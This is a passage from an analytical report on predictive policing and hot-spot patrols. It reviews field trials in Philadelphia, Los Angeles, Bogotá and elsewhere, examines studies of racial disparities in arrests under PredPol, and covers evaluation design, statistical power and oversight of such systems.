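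There is even less evidence on how many weeks in a row police should patrol a place. A foot patrol project in Kansas City significantly reduced violent crime in its first 30 days but not over its full three months, according to *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), a review of 65 studies. In Minneapolis, by contrast, calls about crime were 6% to 13% lower over a year of extra patrols. The Kansas City result gives some support to rotating patrols before their effect fades, but it doesn't show when to move them.

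### Marked cars, unmarked cars and a map at roll call

Ratcliffe and colleagues ran one of the few trials to compare different police responses to the same kind of forecast. They used HunchLab, which picked three 500-foot boxes in each of 20 Philadelphia police districts for an eight-hour shift every day. They randomly divided the districts into four groups of five:

- In "awareness" districts, supervisors showed officers the boxes at roll call and asked them to pay attention there when they could.
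- In "marked car" districts, officers had the same briefing and a marked car also patrolled the boxes, with few other duties.
- In "unmarked car" districts, officers in an unmarked car, often in plain clothes, did this instead.
- In control districts, officers had no access to the forecasts.

The trial covered daytime property crime for three months in the summer of 2015. After a new random assignment, it covered evening and night-time violence for three months the next winter. Officers did not have to spend a set number of minutes in the boxes or make a set number of visits. The table compares property crime in and next to the boxes with property crime in the control districts.

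| Response to the forecast | Property crime | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness only | 11% higher | 57% lower to 175% higher |
| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 57% lower to 184% higher |
| Marked car | 31% lower | 73% lower to 78% higher |

The marked cars had the best result, but the ranges overlap so much that the trial can't show that they worked better than unmarked cars, or that they worked at all. Crime was too rare in such small areas for a clear result. The forecast areas in all five control districts combined had 68 property crimes in 90 days and 24 violent crimes in 92 days. Violent crime was higher in all three treatment groups than in the control group, but with so few cases this may well be chance.

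Other sources overstate the certainty of these results. Braga, Turchan and colleagues list the 31% reduction as statistically significant, although the trial's own paper says it was not. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)* calls the increase in violence in the awareness districts significant, but the paper does not. Its overall verdict, that most of the evidence points to no effect on crime, is a fair summary for a police chief deciding whether to pay for the patrols.

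Even if the 31% figure is right, the benefit was small in absolute terms. A control district had about one property crime in its forecast area every six or seven shifts. At that rate, a marked car would prevent one crime in roughly 21 shifts, or 170 hours of patrol. The trial did not measure stops, searches or residents' opinions, so its results can't be used to compare the harms of the three responses.

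A trial in Peterborough, England, gives stronger support for visible patrols as a deterrent. It used Police Community Support Officers, uniformed staff with few police powers, who made about two extra ten-minute visits a day to the treated hot spots. Williams and Coupe report that crime reports from the public fell by 39% and calls for service by 20% in those hot spots compared with the control hot spots. The trial did not use a forecasting product or compare these staff with fully empowered officers, but it suggests that patrols can deter crime even when the staff have little power to search or arrest.

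### Changing how officers treat people

In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) varied how officers behaved while keeping the amount of policing about the same. Procedural justice means letting people give their side, making decisions neutrally, treating people with respect and showing trustworthy motives. The trial covered 120 high-crime residential streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, for nine months in each city.

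The researchers put 28 officers into pairs with similar backgrounds, then randomly chose one from each pair for 40 hours of training. The other officers had half a day of training on hot spots tactics. The researchers also randomly assigned half the streets to each group. The officers with 40 hours of training spent about 12 to 25 minutes a day on each street, depending on the city, and the other officers spent similar amounts of time on theirs.

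Observers who did not know which officers had the training rode along on 129 shifts. They scored trained officers higher on listening, neutrality and respect, and recorded much less disrespect. Trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. In surveys before and after the trial, residents' views of police harassment and excessive force improved slightly on the trained officers' streets and worsened slightly on the others. The gap was about 0.13 points on a four-point scale for each question.

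The harassment result is fairly solid, but the force result is weaker. Weisburd and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the expected direction. On an ordinary two-sided test, the force result would narrowly miss the 5% threshold. Residents' trust in the police as a legitimate authority did not change, perhaps because other officers still answered many of the emergency calls on the same streets.

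Recorded crime was 14% lower on the trained officers' streets, which is reassuring for a force that fears gentler policing will encourage offenders. But part of the difference may be because officers recorded fewer of the crimes that happened. The total includes drug and disorder offences, which officers often discover themselves, so officers who arrest fewer people may also record fewer crimes. Calls from the public, which depend less on the officers, were 9% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers point out that the fall in recorded crime was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests, which is evidence against the recording explanation.

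Only 14 officers had the training, and the crime analysis treats their 60 streets as separate cases, even though a few unusually good officers could have affected many of them. The trained officers had instructions to build trust as well as reduce crime, so the trial tested the training and the instructions together. The trial is still the best evidence that a force can reduce the harm of hot spot patrols without running fewer of them.

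The trial provides less evidence about how officers should conduct a stop that a forecast has encouraged. *Police stops to reduce crime*, a 2023 review, finds evidence that stops can harm the people stopped, and that intrusiveness and disrespect may explain part of the harm. It finds too few studies to conclude that respectful treatment prevents this harm. Until there are more studies, a rule against making stops because of a forecast is safer than training officers to make them respectfully.

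### Problem-solving or enforcement

A forecast can prompt someone to find out why crime keeps happening at a place, instead of triggering a patrol. *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual sequence of scanning for a problem, analysing its causes, responding to them and assessing the result. If robbers wait outside a bar at closing time, for example, the response might be better lighting and a taxi rank instead of more searches.

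*Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Welsh and Schnell, 2019) reviewed 30 tests of programmes that tried to prevent serious crime by dealing with disorder, such as public drinking and abandoned buildings. Community and problem-solving programmes reduced crime, while aggressive enforcement against disorderly people did not significantly reduce it. All the studies date from before 2013, and the review mostly compares different programmes in different cities.

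The two categories also overlap. The review counts projects in Jersey City and Lowell, Massachusetts, as problem-oriented policing. Braga, Turchan and colleagues describe the same two projects as mostly aggressive enforcement against disorder, with some changes to the places themselves. A force can't cite the projects' results as proof that problem-solving works without enforcement.

Trials that tested several tactics in one area give a more mixed picture.

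| Trial | What police varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County | Extra patrols or problem-solving | Calls fell 5% with patrols and 7% with problem-solving |
| Philadelphia tactics trial | Problem-solving, foot patrols or a focus on repeat offenders | Violent crime fell 42% with the focus on offenders; no significant change with the others |
| St. Louis | Extra patrols with or without officer-initiated enforcement | Gun assaults fell only where officers also took enforcement action |

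These results, all from the hot spots review, don't support a simple rule that softer tactics prevent more crime. But police in Philadelphia carried out both unsuccessful tactics poorly. Officers often left the problem-solving sites to deal with other matters, and the foot patrols did not significantly increase police activity. In St. Louis, the patrols without enforcement differed little from ordinary policing. The trials therefore partly compare tactics police carried out with tactics they did not.

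The clearest reason to prefer problem-solving comes from St. Louis County, where researchers also surveyed residents. In the short term, trust in the police and ratings of their fairness fell in areas with extra patrols, but not in areas with problem-solving. In the longer term, residents of both kinds of area were more willing to cooperate with police. Only seven of the 65 studies in the review looked at relations between police and the community, so most claims about which tactic prevents more crime leave out the tactic's effect on residents.

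Problem-solving takes weeks, so it suits chronic hot spots better than areas that may drop off the forecast the next day. For temporary hot spots, a short, visible police visit is more practical.

### Choosing hot spots under a cap

A force can also build a limit into the software that chooses the places, such as Wheeler's cap on the expected minority share of stops. A simple version of his program is

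maximise Σ cᵢxᵢ

subject to Σ xᵢ = k and Σ sᵢmᵢxᵢ ≤ q Σ sᵢxᵢ

Here cᵢ is the forecast number of crimes in area i, sᵢ is the expected number of stops there, and mᵢ is the minority share of those stops. The program sets xᵢ to 1 for the areas it picks and 0 for the rest. The force chooses k, the number of areas it can patrol, and q, the cap.

Suppose a city has six areas with 150 forecast crimes, and the police can patrol three of the areas. They usually make ten stops a week in each area they patrol.

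| Area | Forecast crimes | Minority share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 95% |
| B | 30 | 90% |
| C | 28 | 85% |
| D | 26 | 50% |
| E | 22 | 40% |
| F | 4 | 10% |

The cap changes which three areas the program picks.

| Cap on minority share | Areas picked | Coverage | Minority share of stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 65% | 90% |
| 80% | A, B, D | 64% | 78% |
| 60% | B, D, E | 52% | 60% |

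The 80% cap lowers coverage by about one percentage point, because D has nearly as much crime as C. The 60% cap lowers it by 13 points and removes the patrol from A, which has the most crime in the city. The force could still patrol A under that cap, but only alongside D and F or E and F, and either plan would cover even less crime. If most victims in A also belong to minority groups, the 60% cap leaves them under-policed, even though it was meant to protect them from over-policing.

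The force could avoid this by limiting stops instead of patrols. If it patrols A, B and D but allows officers only one stop a week in each of A and B, the minority share falls to 57% and coverage stays at 64%. This works only if the patrols can deter crime with fewer stops, which the Peterborough trial makes plausible.

However, officers could meet a percentage cap by making more stops elsewhere. They could keep making ten stops a week in A and in B, raise the number in D from ten to 65, and meet the 60% cap exactly. Nobody in A or B would be better off, and 55 more people in D would face a stop each week. The force should therefore cap the number of stops as well as the minority share, and set a minimum level of protection for any area with a lot of victim-reported serious crime.

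### When targeting could raise total crime

Harcourt argues that some groups may respond less than others to the threat of police, which challenges the assumption that patrols should go where crime is highest. The effect of patrols on total crime depends on how many crimes each extra hour prevents, and that number can be low even in a place with many crimes.

Suppose Eastside has 200 crimes a month, Westside has 100, and each gets 100 hours of patrol a week. The force moves 20 hours from Westside to Eastside, so patrols rise by 20% in Eastside and fall by 20% in Westside. The table shows what happens under three assumptions about how much crime changes when patrols change by 10%.

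| Response in Eastside | Response in Westside | Eastside crimes | Westside crimes | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 12 fewer | 6 more | 6 fewer |
| 1% | 2% | 4 fewer | 4 more | None |
| 1% | 5% | 4 fewer | 10 more | 6 more |

If the two districts respond equally to patrols, the move reduces crime. It increases crime only if Westside responds more than twice as strongly as Eastside, because Eastside has twice as much crime to prevent. Even a perfectly accurate forecast doesn't show which case applies, because it predicts the number of crimes, not how they respond to patrols.

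There is little evidence on whether the responses differ this much. Williams and Coupe mention an earlier trial at 100 hot spots in South Birmingham, where extra patrols cut crime and disorder by 40% at places with medium or high demand for police, but demand rose considerably at the quietest places. This is the opposite of the pattern that would make targeting backfire, although the trial compared places, not groups of people.

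The effect on total crime matters more than the effect inside the forecast boxes. In Philadelphia, most of the officers came from general patrol in the same district, and Ratcliffe and colleagues warn that this could have slowed responses elsewhere. Ratcliffe reports in his own summary that expected property crime across the whole district was 3% to 8% lower with marked cars than in the control districts. This gives no sign that moving the cars raised crime overall, but the trial's statistical limits make it weak evidence. In a Dallas experiment that Braga, Turchan and colleagues include, crime fell by 21% in the treated hot spots, with no significant difference across the wider police beats.

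None of these trials measured whether racial or income groups respond differently to patrols, so Harcourt's condition remains possible but unproven. It matters more when police target a group of people or move many officers between districts than when they move one car between nearby blocks. A force planning to move many officers should test the change in some districts first and count crime in the places that lose patrols.

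### Which limits rest on trials?

The evidence is stronger for rules about how officers behave than for exact limits on the dose.

| Limit | Best available support |
|---|---|
| Share of the city patrolled | Judgement, helped by estimates of police costs |
| Up to 15 minutes per visit | Observational studies and one small trial |
| Visits per day | Observational studies that disagree with common advice |
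| Weeks in a row | Judgement, with a hint from Kansas City that effects fade |
| Visible patrols with few arrests | Field trials |
| Training in respectful treatment | One field trial in three cities |
| Problem-solving instead of enforcement | Field trials with mixed results on crime |
| No stops based on a forecast alone | Legal and ethical argument |
| Cap on racial disparity | Tests on past records |

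A force that has to decide how much to patrol without good evidence can start with a small amount and increase it only if a trial shows a benefit. It also has to check that officers keep to the limit. In Birmingham, officers routinely reported patrolling for 15 minutes when the average was about ten. Purves and Jenkins note that some patrol software records how long officers spend in an area, which would reveal both missed visits and excessive ones. But location data doesn't show whether an officer talked to someone or searched them, so the force also needs a record of every stop and whether a forecast had sent the officer there.

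## Measuring effects and side effects in the field

A police force that records every stop can count one side effect of its patrols. It also needs a fair comparison to learn whether forecasts caused the stops or prevented any crime, because stops and crime both rise and fall for many other reasons.

Atlanta's 2013 trial of PredPol relied on a weak comparison. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two zones where police used the software and rose in the zones without it, according to the R Street Institute. But if police picked zones where crime had just peaked, crime there would probably have fallen anyway. The institute notes that more rigorous tests have found smaller effects.

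### What to record besides crime

| Record | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to each box and minutes there | Without patrols, a forecast can't prevent crime or cause harm | It doesn't show what officers did |
| Stops and searches, by group and result | Police never arrest most of the people they deal with | Officers may not log brief stops |
| Arrests, by group and offence | More drug arrests and more robbery arrests mean different things | A steady total can hide both |
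| Use of force | It can do the most serious harm | There are usually too few cases for a statistical test |
| Complaints | They can reveal abuse that officers don't record | People who distrust the police may not complain |
| Response times elsewhere | Officers in a box can't answer calls in other areas | An average can hide a few very long waits |
| Residents' trust | Patrols can damage it even if nobody is arrested | Those who answer surveys may differ from those who don't |
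| Willingness to report crime | Fewer reports can look like less crime | People may not do what they tell a survey |

Willingness to report crime also affects the crime results. Suppose a district has 100 robberies and victims report 50. Aggressive patrols then make people less willing to call the police, and victims report only 40 of the next 100. Recorded robbery falls by 20%, although just as many people were robbed. Without a victim survey, evaluators would credit the patrols with reducing robbery when they had reduced only reporting.

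Outsiders can rarely get these records. The Markup made more than 100 public records requests to American agencies that had used PredPol. Eleven agencies supplied data on arrests, eight on stops and five on use of force. Only two supplied records of when officers visited the boxes, and one of those covered just two days. A force therefore has to plan its evaluation before the patrols begin.

### Ways to make a fair comparison

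The quickest design randomises days. Each morning, a random draw decides whether officers get the algorithm's map or a different one. The same officers work the same streets under both conditions, so differences between neighbourhoods can't distort the result. But if Monday's patrol still deters burglars on Tuesday, the two kinds of day will look too similar. Residents also experience both kinds of day, so this design can't show whether the patrols changed their trust in the police.

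Researchers can measure trust if they randomise areas instead, with some districts using forecasts for a year and others not. But most cities have few police districts, and with only six, one gang dispute could outweigh any effect of the patrols. A crossover like the Pittsburgh trial reduces this problem, as long as the patrols' effects don't persist after each swap.

A staggered introduction suits a chief who wants every district to have the software eventually. Districts start in a random order, perhaps one every two months, and the districts still waiting serve as the comparison. If crime is falling across the city, later months will have both less crime and more districts with the software, so researchers have to compare districts within the same month. Once the last district starts, researchers have no comparison left for harms that take years to appear.

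A boundary comparison doesn't need random assignment because researchers compare many boxes just above and just below the patrol cut-off. If police patrol the top 24 boxes, the 24th and 25th have almost the same forecast, but only the 24th gets a patrol. Researchers need to know the exact scores, and the comparison fails if commanders move boxes across the cut-off by hand. A patrol may also affect an unpatrolled box next door. Even a sound result applies only to boxes near the cut-off, not to the top-ranked ones that police visit most.

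### Did crime fall in Los Angeles and Shreveport?

Mohler and colleagues randomised days in their Los Angeles trial, which compared the algorithm's boxes with an analyst's over 510 days in three police divisions. They reported that patrols using the algorithm reduced burglary, car theft and theft from cars by 7.4%. This doesn't mean that crime was 7.4% lower on the algorithm's days than on the analyst's. The researchers calculated the figure by fitting a straight line to each kind of day:

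crimes per day = μ − β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

Here μ is a division's daily crime without these patrols, and β is the reduction for each minute of patrol. On algorithm days β was 0.000978, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes. At the average amount of patrol, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have 58, a fall of 7.4%. On analyst days β was 0.000466, which was not statistically significant.

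The researchers randomised the maps but not the time officers spent patrolling. As in Pittsburgh, days with more crime may have left officers less time to patrol. The difference between the two slopes is also smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes contained only 4.7% of the target crimes on days when officers weren't using them. Preventing all of those crimes would not cut the division's crime by 7.4%, so much of the reduction would have to come from preventing crimes outside the boxes.

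A direct comparison of the randomised days is more reliable. The published totals are 1,938 crimes on algorithm days and 2,015 on analyst days. After an adjustment for North Hollywood, which had fewer algorithm days, crime was about 1% higher with the algorithm, with a 95% range from roughly 5% lower to 8% higher. The analyst total leaves out some Southwest shifts. Adding them back would make crime about 1% lower with the algorithm, a difference that chance could easily explain. The comparison doesn't rule out that patrols reduced crime, since officers patrolled on both kinds of day, but it provides little evidence that the algorithm's map prevented more crime than the analyst's.

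The algorithm forecast crime better than the analyst when nobody acted on the predictions. In Southwest, the analyst's boxes contained 2.1% of crimes, and the algorithm's contained more than twice that share. In Maidstone, in Kent, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% and the analyst's 6.8%. A better forecast doesn't reduce crime much if the boxes contain only a small part of it.

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) compared whole police districts in Shreveport, Louisiana. According to CEBCP, police identified small areas at higher risk of property crime each month and sent special operations officers there. The evaluation found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts than in the control districts. The trial had so few districts that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It tested monthly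 forecasts for specialist teams, so it doesn't show whether daily forecast boxes help ordinary patrol officers.

### Arrests on algorithm days and analyst days

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the Los Angeles trial to check for racial bias. It compared arrests on the two kinds of day, first across the three divisions and then inside the boxes. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol. The table adds up their figures for the divisions, with North Hollywood's counts adjusted for its uneven number of days.

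| Group | All arrests, analyst days | All arrests, algorithm days | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,245 (41%) | 2,164 (41%) | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Latino | 2,470 (45%) | 2,447 (46%) | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| White | 755 (14%) | 714 (13%) | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |

Across the divisions, the racial mix of arrests was nearly identical on algorithm days and comparison days. Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was higher on algorithm days, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.40).

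Total arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, from 169 to 326. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. There were about ten arrests per 100 recorded crimes in the analyst's boxes and nine in the algorithm's. Their explanation is reasonable, but the crime count included all LAPD crime types, even those that officers discover themselves. An officer who finds drugs on someone adds both a crime and an arrest, so extra enforcement might barely change the ratio.

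The study did not measure stops or searches. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that these rose without arrests rising too. But by their figures, only about 1.6% of the LAPD's contacts with the public are arrests. At that rate, 1,000 extra contacts would lead to about 16 extra arrests, too few to notice among more than 5,000.

Comparing days also does not measure the burden on places that stay on the list. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were on the map again the next day and 62% were there 30 days later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. Officers therefore kept returning to some blocks for weeks. A survey of residents there could have shown whether they felt protected or harassed.

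### Places with and without a prediction

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compared boxes that PredPol sent to police with similar boxes it did not send. The data came from a large American jurisdiction that Jabri agreed not to name. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added home and commercial burglary to the crimes the software used for its day-shift boxes. Officers began receiving the new boxes, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background.

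This created a natural experiment. Before the change, officers had instructions to patrol the old boxes between calls. After it, some of the old boxes were no longer on their maps, although the software still rated them high-risk under the old rules. Jabri compared the two, adjusting for each box's usual crime level, its recent crimes and whether it was also on the new list. The boxes left off the new list may have had fewer burglaries, so the result depends on how well these adjustments work.

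When police received a box, there were 2.9 fewer serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, a fall of about 30% from the average of 9.3. The 95% range runs from almost no reduction to 5.8 fewer crimes.

To test the result, Jabri also compared boxes just above and just below PredPol's cut-off for selection. PredPol's scores were secret, so Jabri trained a neural network to reproduce them from past crimes. The network correctly classified about 92% of boxes as selected or not, and Jabri dropped the rest. This comparison gave a 64% reduction, which is very large for occasional patrols. Boxes near the cut-off are the hardest to classify, so dropping the misclassified ones may have removed many of the boxes that the comparison depends on.

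The arrest results differed by race. The percentages in the table show how arrests changed relative to Jabri's model estimate of arrests without the prediction. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if patrols affected both groups equally.

| Arrests for serious crime | Change for Black people | Change for white people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime, in the box | 8% fewer | 82% fewer | 0.085 |
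| Violent crime, in the box and its neighbours | 24% more | 68% fewer | 0.019 |
| Property crime, in the box | 70% fewer | 100% fewer | 0.64 |

For violent crime, the gap came mainly from a fall in white arrests, and the changes in Black arrests were well within the range of chance. A wider racial disparity therefore doesn't necessarily mean police arrested more Black people. In traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, there was some evidence that Black arrests rose, and the gap between Black and white people was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

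These results rest on few arrests. One district with 24 boxes a shift would have about 4,400 boxes in the six months before the change. Jabri's model would predict about two arrests of white people and four of Black people for violent crime in all of those boxes combined if there were no patrols. Jabri also tested for differences between Hispanic and white people, for a total of eight tests. None of the gaps would be significant if the threshold were adjusted for that many tests.

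The jurisdiction kept no data on where officers went, so Jabri uses a rise in calls about gunshots in the boxes as indirect evidence of patrols. Officers may have made some of these calls themselves. But the estimated rise, 0.58 calls per 1,000 boxes, is larger than the average in PredPol boxes, 0.49, which is another sign of how imprecise the estimates are.

### How both studies can be right

Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where to patrol in Los Angeles, while Jabri compared places that had a prediction with places that did not. If patrolling any high-crime box changes the racial mix of arrests, Jabri's method could detect the change, but the Los Angeles comparison would not.

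An invented example shows why.

| Condition | Black arrests | White arrests | Black arrests per white arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra patrols | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Patrols in the analyst's boxes | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Patrols in the algorithm's boxes | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |

The last two rows show no difference between the algorithm and the analyst, but comparing either with the first row shows that patrols widened the disparity. Both findings are correct. The Los Angeles result is useful to a chief deciding whether to replace an analyst with software, while Jabri's is more useful for deciding whether to send the extra patrols at all.

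In Los Angeles, only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so even a large change there would hardly affect the totals for a whole division. The target crimes also differed between the cities. The Los Angeles forecasts covered burglary and car crime, while those in Jabri's jurisdiction also included robbery, assault and gunshots.

Jabri concludes that there may be a trade-off between preventing crime and racial equity. The evidence is strong enough to justify a police force checking for the trade-off, but not to estimate how large it would be in another city.

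### Nearly six million leaked predictions

The Markup's 2021 investigation covered 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties, using data that journalists found on an unprotected server. In 32 jurisdictions, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27 jurisdictions, they had a larger share of low-income households. The share of white residents was higher in the least-targeted neighbourhoods in 28 jurisdictions.

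PredPol constantly predicted crime in some neighbourhoods. In Jacksonville, Texas, it made an average of 19 predictions a day for an area with 1,810 residents. The company said the city's police had set up too many shifts, which produced duplicate predictions. The Markup still counted them because police had received them all.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said some reports dated from after police forces had stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed predictions outside the dates it had confirmed with police or from other records. MacDonald also said that the software had no information about race or income, and that residents reported more crime in places with more boxes.

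His last point could be true without making the forecasts fair. Federal survey figures cited by The Markup show that white and higher-income victims were less likely to report crimes, so the software could have missed crime in their neighbourhoods. The investigation compared the predictions with where people lived, not with where crimes happened, so it can't show how much of the pattern differences in reporting explain, or provide a police-to-crime ratio.

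Officers also don't always patrol the locations a system predicts. The LAPD's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at the majority of predicted locations, but more than an hour at some. The Markup found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the jurisdictions that supplied data. It could not tell whether officers were ignoring the predictions, deterring crime or making arrests that would have happened anyway.

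### Were the predictions any good in Plainfield?

Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the software but rarely used it, so its forecasts could be tested without the influence of patrols. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,631 predictions from 2018 for boxes that officers did not visit. A prediction counted as correct if police recorded the predicted type of crime in the box during the shift.

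Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. The company, by then called Geolitica, did not reply. SoundThinking, which was taking over its customers, said it had not bought the source code for the prediction model.

These rates sound worse than they are, because the software made about 80 predictions a day and only about one target crime occurred per day. Even if it had put one box on each of the 336 crimes, only 1.4% of its predictions would have been correct. The share of crimes that fell inside a box is more informative, and it was 10% (34 of 336).

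The Markup concludes that the software did only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the boxes for those crimes covered roughly 2% of the city at any one time. Of 139 crimes, 20 (14%) fell inside them, about seven times as many as with random boxes. For burglary, the boxes did only about twice as well as chance. A simple count of past crimes would have been a better baseline than chance, and the software might not have beaten it.

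The low success rate still matters to residents. If police had followed the robbery and assault predictions, more than 99 of every 100 visits would have been to places with no such crime recorded that shift. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the criminologist David Weisburd warns that if police are sent to the wrong places, "bad things could happen there". The first year's subscription cost $20,500, and Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police said the money could have gone to a summer mentoring programme for children.

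### When crime moves to the next street

If a patrol drives robbers one street away, crime falls on the patrolled street but not in the city. This can also make the patrol look more effective in a trial than it was. Suppose two streets have 10 robberies each, and a patrol on the first moves one robbery to the second. A trial comparing the two streets would then show 18% fewer robberies on the patrolled street (9 against 11), although the total is still 20.

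The largest test of this problem took place in Bogotá. For *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city on an eight-month trial that randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. According to CEBCP, officers visited each street in the patrol group about six times a day, for roughly 15 minutes each time. The city chose the streets without a commercial forecast, but patrolling areas picked by a crime forecast could cause the same kind of displacement.

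The effects on the treated streets were modest and imprecise, and crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to nearby streets. Blattman and colleagues could rule out a reduction of more than 2–3% in the city's total crime. They also found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city. One possible explanation is that burglars who plan ahead can go elsewhere, while someone stopped from attacking in a moment of anger may not attack anyone later.

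Other trials have found less displacement. Jabri counted crimes in each predicted box and the eight boxes around it, and found 4.8 fewer per 1,000, compared with 2.9 fewer in the predicted box alone. This suggests that patrols also reduced crime in the surrounding boxes. But this count could miss some displacement, because a burglar with a car could travel beyond those boxes and crime could also move to a later shift.

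The Bogotá result is a particular concern for forecasts of burglary and car crime, the main targets of many early systems. An evaluation should therefore count crime in a ring around each patrolled area and across the whole city. Comparison streets need to be far enough away that displaced crime doesn't reach them. A dense city may have few such streets, so researchers may have to compare streets at different distances from the patrols.

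### What patrols do to residents

Bogotá's government also wanted the programme to increase the state's legitimacy, according to an earlier version of the study (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017). Crime records can't show whether a programme achieves this. The few hot spot trials that survey residents, such as those in St. Louis County and in the three cities where police were trained to treat people respectfully, have found mixed effects.

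Some harms of policing appear at school or months later. A 2019 study cited by The Markup found that Operation Impact, which increased policing in New York hot spots, lowered the school performance of Black boys from those neighbourhoods. In another 2019 study, boys whom police stopped more often were more likely to report delinquent behaviour up to 18 months later. Patrols that lead to many stops could therefore contribute to later crime that a three-month trial would miss.

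Residents may also stop asking the authorities for help. The Markup describes research in New York in which more police use of force in a neighbourhood led to fewer calls to 311, the city's line for problems such as potholes. If people are also less willing to call 911, a model trained on their reports will underestimate crime there.

These studies show which outcomes to measure, but they concern aggressive policing and don't show that a 15-minute visit from a friendly officer has the same effects. A force could survey residents in patrolled and comparison areas before the patrols begin, a few months later, and after a year or two. It could also track calls about potholes or broken street lights, since patrols should not affect how common these problems are.

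### How many stops does a trial need?

A trial can miss a serious harm simply because it is too small. Suppose researchers compare stops in two equal sets of boxes, one with forecast patrols and one without, and want to know whether the patrols increase stops. They use the conventional 5% threshold and want an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, which statisticians call 80% power. If stops vary in the same way as other random counts, the number they need in the comparison group is about

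C = 7.84 × (2 + d) / d²

Here d is the increase they want to detect, so 0.2 means 20%. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. The last column assumes the comparison boxes have 15 stops a week.

| Increase in stops | Stops needed in the comparison group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 5 weeks |
| 20% | 430 | 7 months |
| 10% | 1,650 | 2 years |
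| 5% | 6,400 | 8 years |

Detecting an increase half as large takes roughly four times as many stops. A three-month trial in these boxes, with about 195 stops in the comparison group, would probably detect a 50% increase but usually miss a 20% increase.

Real trials need more stops than this, because stops come in clusters. One keen officer may make ten in a shift while a colleague makes none. If this clustering triples the variance, the number of stops needed to detect a 20% increase also triples, to about 1,300.

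To detect that stops of Black people rose by 20% more than stops of white people, researchers would need about 940 stops of each group in the patrolled boxes and another 940 of each in the comparison boxes. That is about four times as many stops in total as they would need to detect a 20% increase in all stops.

The Los Angeles trial was too small, by the same formula, to rule out bias inside the boxes. With 169 arrests in the analyst's boxes, it had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 33% in all arrests. With only 20 arrests of white people, it could reliably detect a change in that group only if the number more than doubled. Arrests of Black people in the boxes rose by 122% and arrests of white people by 60%. The gap could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a much larger rise for Black people than for white people. Pittsburgh's four arrests provide even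 less information about race.

"No evidence of harm" can therefore mean either that a trial was precise enough to rule out a large harm or that it could not have detected one. The confidence interval shows which. Suppose police make 100 stops in the comparison boxes and 115 in the patrolled ones. The increase is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% fewer stops to 50% more. A police chief who told residents that the patrols did not increase stops would be claiming more than the trial supports.

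A better approach is to decide before the trial how large an increase would be unacceptable, then continue the patrols only if the top of the range is below that limit. If the limit is 20% and the patrols really have no effect, the trial needs about 470 stops in each group for an 80% chance of passing. A small force may never make that many, but it could run the same trial with several neighbouring forces and combine the results if they all agree beforehand on what counts as a stop.

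## Who checks the system, and when it is stopped

A police force can set a limit before a trial on how many extra stops it would accept. That limit is a weak safeguard if only the police see the figures or nobody has to act on them. A city therefore has to decide who will check the system, which records they will get, and whether they can end the patrols.

### Who can check, and what they can see

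| Who checks | What they can see | Can they stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| The police force | All its own records | Yes, but it chose the system |
| An inspector general | Internal records, if the force kept them | Usually not; they make recommendations |
| An outside auditor or journalist | What the force or vendor releases | No |
| A court | The evidence in one case | Yes, often years later |
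| Residents and the city council, before purchase | The plans and the contract | Yes, by refusing to buy it |

A police force has the easiest access to its own records but little reason to look for problems in them. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that British forces rarely evaluate their AI tools for racial disparities or publish the results. One improvement would be to give someone inside the force the job of asking awkward questions, as Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, suggested at a 2024 workshop (National Academies, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*, 2025). He said that fire departments already have officers who monitor internal practices, but that police training does not teach people to ask whether a tactic is fair or harmful.

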